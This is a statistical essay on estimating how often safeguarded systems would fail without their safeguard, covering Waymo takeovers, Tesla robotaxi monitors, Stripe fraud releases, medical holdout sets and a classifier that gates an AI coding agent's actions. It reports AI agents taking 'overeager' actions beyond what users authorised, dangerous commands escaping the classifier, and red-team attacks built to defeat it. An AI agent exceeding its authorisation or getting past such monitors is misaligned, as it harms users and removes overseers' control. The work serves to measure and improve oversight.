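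Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, uses stratified audits to estimate how often its vehicles behave badly. Terres, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Behavioral event detection and rate estimation for autonomous vehicle evaluation*, describe algorithms that search driving logs for candidate events and are tuned to miss as few as possible. Tiers of increasingly expert reviewers then discard the false alarms. At each tier, reviewers examine only a random share of the candidates that reach them. If m is the number of miles, e₀ the number of candidates, n_t the number that tier t reviews and e_t the number it passes on, the estimated rate with T tiers is

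(e_T / m) × (e₀/n₁) × (e₁/n₂) × … × (e_{T−1}/n_T).

For example, the algorithms might flag 1,000 candidates in a million miles. The first tier reviews 400 and passes on 80, the second reviews 40 of those and passes on 20, and the third reviews 10 and confirms 4. The estimate is 4 × 2.5 × 2 × 2, or 40 events per million miles. Waymo can calculate this at any point before reviewers finish.

Terres and colleagues compared three ways of putting a 90% interval around such an estimate. When events were rare, with 11 expected in total, and reviewers had examined few of the candidates, the intervals from two standard methods contained the true rate as little as 60% of the time. Intervals from the third method, based on the gamma distribution, contained it 97% of the time but were up to three times as wide as the narrowest alternative. This method calculates the upper limit as if reviewers had confirmed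 one more event, in the group where each event has the largest weight. If they have confirmed none, the one-sided 95% limit is three times that weight, as in the rule of three.

For the coding company, concentrating audits on high-scoring actions makes escapes much easier to find but harder to rule out. Suppose the company spends the other 5,021 of its 10,000 audits on the remaining 99% of allowed actions. It has only a 2% chance of finding any of the four escapes there, and each one found would add 196 to the estimate. If it finds 15 escapes in the high-scoring group and none elsewhere, the estimate is 30, close to the true 34. But the 95% upper limit is about 600, twice the limit from a uniform audit that found nothing, because only half as many audits went to low-scoring actions. Evidence that failures rarely receive low scores would lower the limit, but it would have to come from another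 source, such as a test with known failures.

Adding the 30 estimated escapes to the 167 failures among the stops gives 197 failures in the month, without using a catch rate. The same figures imply a catch rate of 85% (167 of 197), so the audit can also be used to check the classifier's test results.

Terres and colleagues assume that their algorithms miss nothing and that their reviewers make no mistakes. They acknowledge that measuring those misses would mean searching a very large collection of ordinary driving for a few events. The coding company cannot assume the same of its classifier.

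### Verifying only what someone noticed

A company that labels its stops carefully but learns of escapes only from complaints will overestimate its classifier's catch rate. In the example, it would confirm 166 stopped failures and hear of 8 or 9 escapes. Dividing 166 by about 174.5 gives an apparent catch rate of 95%, when the true rate is 83%. Medical researchers call this *verification bias*. A medical test appears to miss fewer cases than it does when patients who test positive are more likely to have a definitive examination than those who test negative.

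Inverse weighting can correct this, as it did for interrupted tasks. If people notice a quarter of escapes, each incident counts as four, and the 8.5 expected incidents become 34. The correction works only if noticed and unnoticed escapes are alike in whatever affects the classifier. A deleted database produces a complaint within minutes, while a leaked password may go unnoticed for months, so a company that relies on complaints could badly misjudge how well it catches leaks. A random audit of the allowed actions avoids the problem because the company chooses which cases to verify.

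### Comparing two detectors

*Capture-recapture* uses the overlap between two detectors to estimate how many failures both missed. Ecologists use the same method to count animals, by marking those they catch and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If one detector finds n₁ failures, another finds n₂, and both find b of the same ones, the estimated total is

n₁n₂ / b.

Suppose the company runs a second detector over all the month's actions and confirms the failures that each one flags. The classifier caught 166 failures, and the second detector caught 120, including 110 that the classifier also caught. The second detector therefore caught 66.3% of the failures that the classifier caught. If it also caught 66.3% of the failures that the classifier missed, the total number of failures would be 120/0.663, or about 181.

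The true total is 200. The two detectors together found 176 failures, so 24 remain, but the method estimates that only five do. The second detector caught 66% of the failures the classifier caught but only 10 of the 34 it missed, or 29%. Some failures are hard for both detectors to recognise, so the overlap is larger than it would be if their misses were unrelated, and the estimate is too low. The estimate would be too high if the detectors tended to catch different kinds of failure, but two classifiers built on similar models are more likely to miss the same ones.

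Anthropic's August 2026 study of 1,053 testers can be used to check the method, because the researchers planted every dangerous command and so knew the true total. They also ran the same commands past the classifier that approves actions in place of the user in Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic reports how many commands the testers and the classifier each caught, and how many only one of them caught, which is enough to fill in the table.

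| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Capture-recapture gives 143 × 937/137, or about 978 commands. That total is only 7% too low, but it implies that 35 commands got past both the tester and the classifier, and the actual number was 110. The testers rejected 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked and 5% of those it allowed. The testers and the classifier therefore tended to miss the same commands, even though a person and a classifier might be expected to make different mistakes.

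Zhang and colleagues found that the order-taking agent's judge, which read one reply at a time, was better at spotting faults visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic, than faults that required comparing several turns of a conversation. A second judge that also read one reply at a time would miss many of the same faults, so a detector that examined the final state of the order would be a better addition.

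### How well Anthropic's miss rate is known

The 17% miss rate that Anthropic published in March 2026 corresponds to about 9 misses among 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. The count of 9 is inferred from the percentage. The Wilson 95% interval, a standard choice for small samples, is 9% to 30%. The published rates may be averages over several runs, since the 6.6% that Anthropic gives for the first stage does not match any whole number out of 52. Repeating the test on the same 52 actions would not make them represent a wider range of failures.

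This uncertainty matters more if the company estimates the total from escaped failures than from stopped ones. Dividing its 34 escaped failures by the miss rate gives an estimated total between 114 and 362, while dividing its 166 stopped failures by the catch rate gives one between 183 and 236. The second range is narrower because the catch rate, at 70% to 91%, is much less uncertain relative to its size than the miss rate, at 9% to 30%.

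The interval doesn't account for how the 52 actions were chosen. Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee denied the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the set contains no failures that everyone overlooked. In the tester study, the classifier missed six of the 143 commands that testers rejected (4%), but 11% of all 1,053. An evaluator who collected only the commands that people had caught would therefore have estimated the miss rate at less than half its actual value. The bias in the set of 52 is probably smaller, because it includes some actions that users approved and other people flagged later. Anthropic also used the set to tune the first stage and compare designs, which would tend to make the results better than they would be on new cases.

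Anthropic's other tests produced different miss rates. The table applies each of them to the coding company's counts.

| Test | Share missed | Total implied by 166 stopped failures | Total implied by 34 escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 real overeager actions | 17% | 200 | 200 |
| 1,053 planted dangerous commands | 11% | 187 | 309 |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements to the classifier | 7% | 178 | 486 |
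| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | 5.7% | 176 | 596 |

The larger tests give more precise rates, but only for invented failures. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed its attacks to defeat the classifier, and Anthropic warns that the 7% does not apply to real traffic. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas in most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A catch rate therefore depends on the mix of failures as well as on the classifier. Edwards and colleagues make the same point about medical tests, whose measured error rates are useful only if they carry over to the population under study. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found that auto mode missed 81.0% of unsafe actions (95% interval 73.8–87.4%) on deliberately ambiguous tasks,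 but they do not consider this directly comparable with the 17% on real traffic.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions. Because these are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions, the difference does not by itself show that the classifier prevents more harm than users do. Suppose that each mode had 100,000 sessions, of which 240 involved serious harm and were flagged. If the safety systems flagged 3,800 manual sessions and 10,000 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes were equally safe. The safety systems could also have flagged manual sessions at a higher rate than auto mode sessions, in which case auto mode's advantage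 would be larger than it appears.

The sessions may have differed in other ways. Auto mode was not yet the default, so its users had chosen it and may have differed from other users, as may those who choose to bypass permission checks. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Longer tasks would tend to make auto mode look worse, since a longer session offers more opportunities for harm.

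A model graded the harm in each session, so the two percentages are alarm rates that may need correcting. If the grader wrongly marked 2% of harmless sessions in both modes and caught 90% of harmful ones, the Rogan-Gladen formula would change 6.3% to 4.9% and 2.4% to 0.5%. The gap between the modes would be about elevenfold instead of less than threefold. If the grader was stricter with one mode than the other, the gap could shrink or disappear. To check this, people would have to label a random sample of sessions from each mode.

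## Judging what the stopped events would have led to

It is often hard to tell whether a stopped event would have done harm, because a good supervisor intervenes before the danger is clear. Many interventions also have nothing to do with danger. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reports that only a tiny fraction of the times Waymo's test cars left automated mode were related to safety. The analyst therefore has to estimate how likely each event was to end in harm if it had not been stopped.

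### From interventions to expected failures

Let qᵢ be the probability that stopped event i would have caused the specified harm if it had continued. If there were k stopped events and E escaped failures in N units of exposure, the estimated unprotected rate is

(E + q₁ + q₂ + … + q_k) / N.

If reviewers judge only a random sample of the stops, the analyst divides each qᵢ by that event's chance of selection. Suppose reviewers place the coding company's 4,165 stopped actions in three groups:

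| Reviewers' judgement | Stopped actions | Probability of harm | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly harmless | 3,665 | 0.1% | 4 |
| Possibly harmful | 400 | 20% | 80 |
| Probably harmful | 100 | 82% | 82 |
| Total | 4,165 | | 166 |

Reviewers who had to answer yes or no would report 100 failures if they counted only the probable ones and 500 if they also counted the possible ones. Adding the probabilities gives 166, the true number. As with an engineer's yes-or-no labels, small errors about harmless stops add up. Giving each stop in the largest group a 1% chance of harm instead of 0.1% would add 33 failures to the estimate.

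The sum is right on average even if the events are related, for example because one misleading instruction led to several of them. But in that case the true total could be much further from the sum, so the analyst should allow for a wider range.

### Why takeover rates are a poor measure of safety

Developers of automated cars have often cited the miles between takeovers by a human driver as a sign of progress, but a car with fewer takeovers could still crash more often without the driver. For example, one car might have 100 takeovers in a million miles, each with a 1% chance of having prevented a crash, while another has 20 over the same distance, each with a 20% chance. Without the takeovers, the first car would have had one crash on average, and the second would have had four.

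Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that extrapolating the trend in takeovers is useful for planning a test programme but not for claiming that a car is safe. Takeovers can become rarer because the software has improved, but also because the car has moved to easier roads or its operators trust it more.

A study of human drivers illustrates the difficulty. Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Learning from Disengagements*, analysed 25 people learning to drive cars remotely in Las Vegas, with a safety driver on board. The safety drivers took over 183 times in about 14,292 km because of something the trainee had done, and takeovers became much less frequent over each trainee's first 400 km. Hans and Adamy plausibly attribute this decline to learning, but it could also occur if safety drivers relaxed as they got to know a trainee. Safety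 drivers also took over when a trainee departed from an announced manoeuvre or broke a traffic rule, whether or not a collision was likely.

### How Waymo simulated the missing outcomes

Schwall and colleagues tried to work out what would have happened after each takeover. They studied 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators, and another 65,000 miles with nobody behind the wheel. Their procedure had six steps:

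1. Load the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration just before the takeover into a simulator, along with its recorded sensor data.
2. Run the driving software from that point and simulate the car's path over the next few seconds.
3. Check whether the simulated car ever overlaps with the recorded positions of other road users. If it doesn't, record no contact.
4. If it does, replace the other road user's recorded movements with a model of how a person would have braked or swerved.
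5. Check again for contact.
6. Grade the severity of any contact from what the car hit, the speed and the angle.

The fourth step prevents some false collisions. Suppose a Waymo car slows for a pedestrian near a crossing, and the operator sees that the pedestrian is not going to cross and speeds up again, so the driver behind never needs to brake. In the simulation the Waymo car keeps slowing, and the recorded path of the car behind would run into it, although a real driver would probably have slowed down too.

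Waymo ran each simulation with the software the car was using at the time. Waymo had used the same takeovers to improve its newer software, so simulating with that software would have given misleadingly good results. A coding company should likewise judge what a stopped event would have led to by using the version of the agent that was running then.

More than 99.9% of the takeovers led to no simulated contact. Over the whole period, the cars made contact 20 times, or 3.2 times per million miles. Schwall and colleagues listed two of these contacts under their simulated outcomes because they would have been worse without the operator. Their totals are therefore 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts, or about 2.9 per million miles for actual contacts alone and 7.6 for both together.

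The operators changed the kinds of collision as well as the number. The last column of the table gives each kind's share of human drivers' fatal crashes on American urban roads with speed limits up to 45 mph.

| Kind of contact | Actual | Simulated | Share of fatal human crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 | 5% |
| Crossing or turning | 1 | 14 | 24% |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 | 1% |
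| Head-on | 0 | 1 | 9% |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 | under 0.1% |
| Pedestrian or cyclist running into the car | 1 | 2 | 1% |
| Total | 18 | 29 | |

The actual contacts suggest that other drivers sometimes hit the car from behind, which an operator can do little to prevent, especially when the car is stationary. The simulated contacts include many more collisions at junctions, which kill far more people and which an alert operator can often prevent. Multiplying the 18 actual contacts by a single correction factor would therefore give a badly wrong mix of collision types.

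Thirty of the 47 contacts were too mild for anyone to expect an injury. Fourteen of these actually happened, and the other 16 occurred only in simulation. The remaining 17 contacts had at least a 10% chance of causing a minor injury, but only four of these actually happened. On these figures, removing the operators would roughly double the number of mild contacts and quadruple the number of more serious ones. Eight contacts were severe enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle, and five of these reached that severity only in simulation.

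No contact, actual or simulated, fell into the two most severe categories. By the rule of three, this puts an upper limit of about 0.5 per million miles on the rate of such crashes. Because the simulations cover the stopped events, the limit applies to the car without its operator and doesn't need to be divided by a miss rate. It depends on the simulations being right. Schwall and colleagues say that 6.1 million miles is too few to draw meaningful conclusions about crashes this severe.

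### One reaction per simulation

Waymo's reaction models were deterministic, so they always gave the same response to the same situation. Schwall and colleagues chose them for simplicity and acknowledge that real people vary. Suppose 80% of drivers would have braked in time in 100 similar takeovers. A model of a typical driver would predict no collisions, when about 20 were likely. If only 40% would have braked in time, the model might predict 100 collisions instead of 60.

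These errors may not cancel out, because takeovers without a simulated contact far outnumber the others. If at least 27 simulated contacts made up less than 0.1% of takeovers, there were more than 27,000 takeovers. If each had a 0.1% chance of a collision that the model rounded down to zero, that would add at least 27 expected contacts, nearly doubling the simulated total. The real addition is probably smaller, since most takeovers were routine, but the published results don't show how much smaller.

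Waymo's procedure could also miss some collisions because it used reaction models only when the simulated car overlapped with a recorded path. For example, a driver might begin to pull out, see the Waymo car swerve under its operator's control, and stop. The recording would then contain a stationary car, which the simulated Waymo might pass safely. The procedure as described would count this case as harmless, even though the driver might have kept going without the swerve.

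Some results depended on a judgement about how a particular person would have acted. In one simulation, the Waymo car stopped and a car travelling the wrong way hit it at 29 mph. Schwall and colleagues assumed that the other driver would not have swerved, because the driver's behaviour suggested impairment or fatigue. This seems reasonable, but someone who thought the driver had a 50% chance of swerving in time would count half a collision instead of a whole one.

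Waymo also made all these judgements about its own product. It built the driving software, the simulation and the reaction models, and one stated aim of the paper was to increase public confidence in automated vehicles. The paper describes the contacts in enough detail for outsiders to question them, but a mistake that favoured Waymo would more likely be among the thousands of takeovers it classed as harmless. An independent reviewer would therefore learn more from a random sample of the safety-related takeovers.

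### Comparing the simulations with later driverless records

The old simulations are hard to check against the record of Waymo's driverless taxis. The 2020 study contains a very small check of its own. At 7.6 contacts per million miles, the 65,000 driverless miles should have produced about half a contact, and they produced one. Even this result is hard to interpret, because Schwall and colleagues ended the driverless period in September 2020 to include that collision.

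A much larger record comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied crash reports that companies must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. After they removed duplicates, incidents on private property and events that were not crashes, 372 crashes of driverless Waymo cars remained from July 2021 to December 2024. The cars drove about 50 million miles in that time, a rate of 7.4 crashes per million miles.

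This is very close to the 7.6 from the simulations, but it doesn't validate them. The software had changed over several years, partly in response to the takeovers in the simulations. The cars had also moved beyond Phoenix, and about 22 million of the 50 million miles were in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Schwall and colleagues counted every contact, including a pedestrian walking into a stationary car, while Teoh and colleagues excluded minor events such as a parking gate hitting the roof. The rates could be similar only because better software offset harder roads. A clean test would run the same software on the same roads, with and without an operator, and count the same kinds of contact.

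Changing only the definition of a crash can change the estimated rate several-fold. Teoh and colleagues also asked which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and found 64 that certainly or possibly qualified. This gives 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. These rates are useful for comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers, but neither can be compared with the 7.6 from 2020. The 1.28 isn't quite an unprotected rate, because Waymo's cars can still get advice from remote staff.

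According to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes*, Waymo's reported crashes fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. The 2023 figure must cover different crashes or different miles from the IIHS study, which found only 224 crashes that year for all companies combined, although Waymo's driverless cars covered 9.1 million miles. Since June 2025, NHTSA has not required companies to report many of the most minor incidents, which may explain part of the later fall.

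### What Tesla's crash rate leaves out

Tesla's robotaxis first carried passengers in Austin in 2025, with a safety monitor in the car. *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* (Jacobs) reports nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles between July and November of that year, or 18 per million miles. This is a residual rate, since it counts only the crashes that the monitors did not prevent. If the monitors prevented half of all crashes, the cars would have had 36 per million miles on their own. If they prevented 90%, the rate would have been 180. The crash reports do not show what share the monitors prevented.

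Tesla began removing the monitors in January 2026. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of the company, counts 43 robotaxi crashes in NHTSA's data through September, 19 involving cars with monitors and 24 involving driverless cars. It reports that the driverless cars covered nearly two million miles, which implies about 12 crashes per million miles.

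On these figures, the cars crashed less often after the monitors left, but this is weak evidence against having monitors. Tesla may have removed them only where it expected the cars to do well, and it was changing its software throughout. The new rate is also uncertain. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, an article written partly with AI, cites a Tesla claim of 3.11 million driverless miles by mid-October with no injuries. If both mileage figures are right, Tesla drove more than a million of those miles in about two weeks. The newsletter also counts a driverless crash that put someone in hospital.

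AutoGuide reports a median speed of 1 mph before these crashes, so comparing their total with police-reported crashes among human drivers would make Tesla look worse than it is.

As another safeguard, remote operators can take control of the driverless cars. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* notes that Tesla does not disclose how often they do so. In each of the five crashes, the operator was driving. According to Motorhead, four of the cars had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took over.

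An intervention can cause harm as well as prevent it. A stationary car that an operator drives into a fence would probably not have hit the fence by itself, so its crash belongs in the residual rate but not in the unprotected rate. An analyst who adds the prevented crashes to every recorded crash will wrongly attribute this one to the software. The coding company should likewise exclude from its unprotected rate any harm caused by its classifier, such as data corrupted when the classifier stops an agent halfway through a database update.

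### What near misses reveal about crashes

Traffic engineers have long tried to estimate crash rates from near misses, which are more common. They call an event a *traffic conflict* when two road users would have collided if neither had taken evasive action. Gary Davis and colleagues treat crashes and conflicts as outcomes of the same process, whose result depends on the starting conditions and on how quickly and strongly someone reacts. If researchers know the starting conditions and how reactions vary, they can calculate how often a similar event would end in a crash.

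Suppose a car is travelling at speed v when an obstacle appears at distance d, and the car can brake with deceleration b. It will stop in time only if the driver reacts within

t = d/v − v/(2b).

A driver who is travelling at 15 metres per second towards an obstacle 40 metres away, and who can brake at 7 metres per second squared, has about 1.6 seconds to start braking. If 5% of drivers take longer than that, the event has a 5% chance of ending in a crash, and 100 such events would produce about five crashes. A deterministic model in which everyone reacts in one second would predict none.

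Andrew Tarko has worked on a related approach that uses the distribution of how close conflicts came to a collision. Suppose that in a million miles, 400 conflicts come within one second of a collision, 100 within three-quarters of a second, and 25 within half a second. The number falls by a factor of four with each quarter-second. If that pattern continued down to zero, there would be about 1.6 crashes. If the number instead fell by a factor of eight in each of the last two quarter-seconds, perhaps because people try harder to avoid a crash at the last moment, there would be only 0.4. The observed conflicts fit both predictions equally well.

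Both approaches can miss crashes that have different causes from near misses. A sleeping driver takes no evasive action, and so adds to the crashes but to few of the conflicts that researchers learn from. Safety operators also remove the most informative conflicts from the record, because they take over before the cars get very close. The researcher then has to simulate how close the cars would have come, as Waymo did, or use only conflicts that the software resolved by itself.

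For AI agents, there is seldom a measure of closeness to harm as convenient as time to collision. For example, no interval of time or distance separates a command that deletes the wrong directory from one that deletes the right one. Some partial measures exist, such as whether a backup was available or how many more steps the agent needed before it could do harm. These may not predict harm as smoothly as distance predicts a crash, so that assumption needs to be tested.

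### Replaying and reviewing stopped agent actions

The coding company could adapt Waymo's procedure by saving everything relevant at each stop, including the files, permissions, conversation and version of the agent. It would then rebuild that state in a copy with no connection to real systems, allow the blocked action to run, and let the agent continue until the task ended. The agent might correct its mistake, for example by restoring a deleted file, or it might do something worse.

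An agent may act differently each time, so a single replay doesn't establish the probability of harm for one event. If 6 of 20 replays end in harm, the estimate is 30%, with a 95% interval of about 15% to 52%. To estimate the total across all stops, replaying 1,000 randomly chosen stops once each is usually better than replaying 50 stops 20 times each, because the larger sample covers more kinds of event. One replay per stop is enough as long as the agent's behaviour and the simulated users' reactions vary as they would in practice. Waymo's method ran each simulation once, but it fell short because it used the same typical reaction every time.

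A copy can show that a file was deleted, but it often can't show how much the loss would matter. If an agent sends a password to a fake server, the harm in the real case would depend on who controlled the real server and whether anyone changed the password in time. A user might also have spotted a problem and cancelled the task. Estimating these outcomes requires human judgement, just as Waymo's simulations required a model of other drivers.

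Several reviewers should judge the actions independently, with the classifier's score and verdict hidden and some allowed actions mixed in, as when an engineer labels stops. They should give probabilities, and the company should average these instead of taking a vote. If three reviewers each think an action had a 30% chance of causing harm, a majority vote would record it as harmless, and 100 such actions would contribute no failures instead of 30. The company can also repeat the calculation separately with each reviewer's figures. If the totals are 90, 160 and 310, disagreement between reviewers matters more than sample size.

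Teoh and colleagues used a partly similar procedure to decide which crashes a reasonable person would report to the police. Three authors read the accounts and coded each crash as yes, maybe or no, accepting any answer on which two agreed and discussing the rest. They then compared the codes with whether the federal data mentioned police involvement:

| Authors' judgement | Crashes | Share with police involvement | Approximate number |
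|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 68% | 54 |
| Maybe | 79 | 42% | 33 |
| No | 577 | 16% | 92 |

The judgements put the groups in the right order, but about half of the crashes with police involvement were in the "no" group because that group was so large. Police involvement is an imperfect check on these judgements, since officers may attend a trivial crash because it involves a robotaxi. Still, a company that reviewed its stops this way and ignored those marked "no" could miss a large share of its failures.

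The company needs a similar check on its own reviewers. It can have them rate allowed actions with any sign of the outcome removed, then compare their probabilities with what happened. Suppose that in a random sample of allowed actions rated at a 20% chance of harm, only 10% caused harm. If the same correction applied to the 400 stopped actions rated at 20%, they would contribute 40 failures instead of 80, and the total would fall from 166 to 126. But the stopped actions may be more dangerous than allowed actions with the same rating, so the correction could lower the estimate too much. A hidden-odds limit can show how much this might matter.

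Escaped failures are especially valuable for this check because they are known to have done harm. But even good reviewers will not give them probabilities near 100%. If the probabilities in the company's three groups are exactly right, the average rating of a real failure is only about 50%, because nearly half of the failures are in the group rated at 20%. A company that tested its reviewers only on escaped failures, and doubled all their probabilities to compensate for the low ratings, would double a correct estimate. The test also has to include harmless actions, with both kinds weighted to match how often they occur. The company knows of only 8 or 9 escapes a month, most of them probably conspicuous, so it may take a year or more to collect enough for a useful test.

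Replaying each task to its end can also lead the company to count the same harm twice. If the classifier stopped an agent three times during one task, a replay from the first stop already includes whatever the agent would have done later. The company should therefore judge only the first stop in each task. In the earlier example, 6 of the 34 escaped failures came after a stop in the same task, so the company should add the stops it judges would have led to harm to the other 28. If the company also counts each task with several escapes only once, the total estimates how many tasks would have ended in harm.

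## Withholding the safeguard from a random share of cases

Reviewers' opinions and statistical corrections are both substitutes for outcomes that nobody saw. A company can see some of those outcomes by randomly selecting events the safeguard would have stopped and letting them run.

Weights estimated from records failed in the earlier example because the supervisor recognised a fragile database that the log did not mention. If a random-number generator decides which stopped actions to release, nothing about an action can affect its chance of release, whether or not the log records it. The company also knows each weight exactly, because it set the chance itself. Let πᵢ be the chance of releasing stopped action i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the action turns out to be a failure and 0 if not. The estimated number of failures among the stops is

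F = sum of yᵢ/πᵢ over the released actions.

A failure with a 5% chance of release adds 20 to this sum 5% of the time and nothing otherwise, so it adds one on average.

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues make the same comparison in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (2023), for a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. If the hospital assigns follow-up appointments at random with known probabilities, weighting gives an unbiased estimate of the model's accuracy. If doctors choose who gets an appointment, weighting again depends on overlap and complete records, and overlap is more likely to fail when the model is accurate.

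Kreditech made some loans without scoring the applicants, and the results show how misleading the visible cases can be. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* ranked a set of models by their accuracy on applicants accepted in the usual way, and again by their accuracy on the unscored sample. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.013, so a lender who picked the best model on its accepted applicants would have done about as well picking one at random.

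### Stripe's random releases

Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, blocks charges that its fraud model flags as risky, so it never learns whether they were fraudulent. In a 2015 talk, *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, Manapat described adding a small amount of randomness to these decisions. He explained the method in more detail in a 2018 version of the talk.

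In the simplest version of Stripe's method, the company lets through a random 5% of the charges it would otherwise block. In Manapat's invented example, 100,000 of a million charges score above the blocking threshold of 50, and Stripe releases 5,000 of them. If 4,000 of those are fraudulent, then about 80,000 of the 100,000 are. Another 10,000 fraudulent charges score below the threshold and go through, so the model catches about 80,000 of 90,000 fraudulent charges, or 89%.

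Manapat prefers to lower the chance of release as the score rises. The chance is highest just above the threshold, where the model is least certain, and may be only one in 1,000 or 10,000 at the top score. Stripe logs the score, the chance of release, the original decision and the action it took. It can use these records to evaluate any number of new models or thresholds, including looser ones.

The method also provides training data. A model trained only on charges that Stripe allowed would have too few examples of the fraud that Stripe already blocks. Senthil Nathan, in *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, describes such models as forgetting how to detect that fraud.

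Very low chances of release made Stripe's estimates unstable. A charge released with a chance of one in 10,000 has a weight of 10,000, so the 90-day estimates jumped whenever such a charge entered or left the window. Deciding separately on each repeated attempt also lets more fraud through. If a fraudster tries a card ten times and each attempt has a 5% chance of release, at least one gets through 40% of the time. Manapat recommends deciding once for a whole checkout session. The coding company should likewise decide once per task, at the first stop, and leave the classifier off for the rest of any task it releases. Otherwise, a second stop could hide the outcome of the first release.

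It is unclear whether Stripe still releases charges at random. Stripe's *How we built it*, a later account of its fraud system, does not mention the practice. It reports that about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and that the system wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. If the system also caught 80% of fraud, about 44% of the blocked payments would be fraudulent. Only 4% of the coding company's stops are failures, so it would have to release about eleven times as many cases as Stripe to see as many failures as Stripe would see fraudulent payments.

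### How many actions to release

Suppose the coding company releases 5% of its 4,165 stopped actions into an isolated copy of its systems. That gives about 208 cases, with 8.3 failures on average. Each failure counts for 20, so the estimate averages 166, the true number of failures among the stopped actions. Its standard error is about 20 × √8.3, or 58. If the company saw eight failures, it would estimate 160, with a 95% interval of roughly 70 to 315. It would then add the escaped failures, which it has to count separately.

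When failures are a small share of stops, the relative standard error is close to 1/√k, where k is the number of failures seen. To bring it down to 20%, the company needs to see about 25 failures, which takes about 625 releases.

| Relative standard error | Failures needed | Actions to release | Months needed at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 35% | 8.3 | 208 | 1 |
| 20% | 25 | 625 | 3 |
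| 10% | 100 | 2,500 | 12 |

An engineer who labelled 1,000 stopped actions put the number of failures between 123 and 225, a much narrower range than one month of releases provides. But that range depends on the engineer's labels being correct. The company could use both methods by having the engineer label the released actions before they run and then checking the labels against the results.

### Releasing some kinds of action more often

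The company can release the same number of actions and get a more or less precise answer, depending on which ones it favours. If group g contains F_g failures and each has a chance π_g of release, the variance of the estimate is approximately

F₁/π₁ + F₂/π₂ + …

In the earlier grouping by classifier score, the 3,665 stopped actions with medium scores included 16 failures, and the 500 with high scores included 150. The table compares three ways of releasing 208 actions.

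| Rule | Chance of release, medium scores | Chance of release, high scores | Failures released | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 5% | 5% | 8.3 | 58 |
| Favour high scores | 2.7% | 22% | 33 | 36 |
| Favour medium scores | 5.5% | 1% | 2.4 | 124 |

The second rule sets each group's chance of release in proportion to the square root of its failure probability, which makes high-scoring actions about eight times as likely to run. This is close to the best possible rule for 208 releases. It is a good choice in an isolated copy, but on live systems it would let through four times as many failures as giving every action the same chance of release.

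The third rule resembles Stripe's falling curve. It lets few failures through, but each high-scoring failure it releases counts as 100 in the estimate. In about 22% of months the company would release no high-scoring failures, and its estimate in those months would average 16. Giving every stopped action the same chance of release is better for counting failures while letting as few through as possible. Releasing 1.4% of all stopped actions would also let through about 2.4 failures, but with a standard error of 107 instead of 124. A falling curve makes more sense for choosing a threshold, because the cases near the threshold are the most relevant to that choice.

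Randomising can also reduce the data collected where it is needed. When Feng and colleagues simulated a sudden decline in a model's accuracy, random assignment sped up detection if the decline affected predictions for patients who received a follow-up appointment. It delayed detection if the decline affected predictions for patients without one, because without randomisation doctors put more patients in that group. The coding company avoids this loss if it randomises only the actions its safeguard would stop and lets the others run as before.

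### Holdout sets in medicine

A medical risk score becomes less accurate as the population changes, so it needs to be retrained on new data. If those data came from patients whose doctors acted on the score, the retrained score would underestimate the risk under ordinary care, for the same reason that Dyagilev and Saria's model underestimated the danger of a high temperature. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2023) propose retraining the score on a *holdout set*, a group of patients whose doctors do not receive it.

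Retraining only on patients whom doctors left untreated after seeing their scores doesn't help, because those patients tended to have low scores. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) warns that checking a model only on untreated patients can cause false alarms for the same reason. Patients in a holdout set go without the score but can still have any treatment their doctor recommends, much as a user of the coding agent might go without the classifier but still review the agent's work.

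A larger holdout set makes the next score more accurate but leaves more patients without the current one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues define the best size as the n that minimises the total cost

k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n),

where N is the number of patients, k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient with a score trained on n others. At the best size, the harm from withholding one more score equals the benefit to everyone else of training on one more patient. If k₂(n) has the form c + a/n, the best size is

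n = √(aN/(k₁ − c)),

so a population four times as large needs a holdout set only twice as large. The 625 releases that the coding company needs to estimate its failure rate do not depend on how much traffic it has. If it also wanted to retrain its classifier, it would have a reason to release more actions as its traffic grew.

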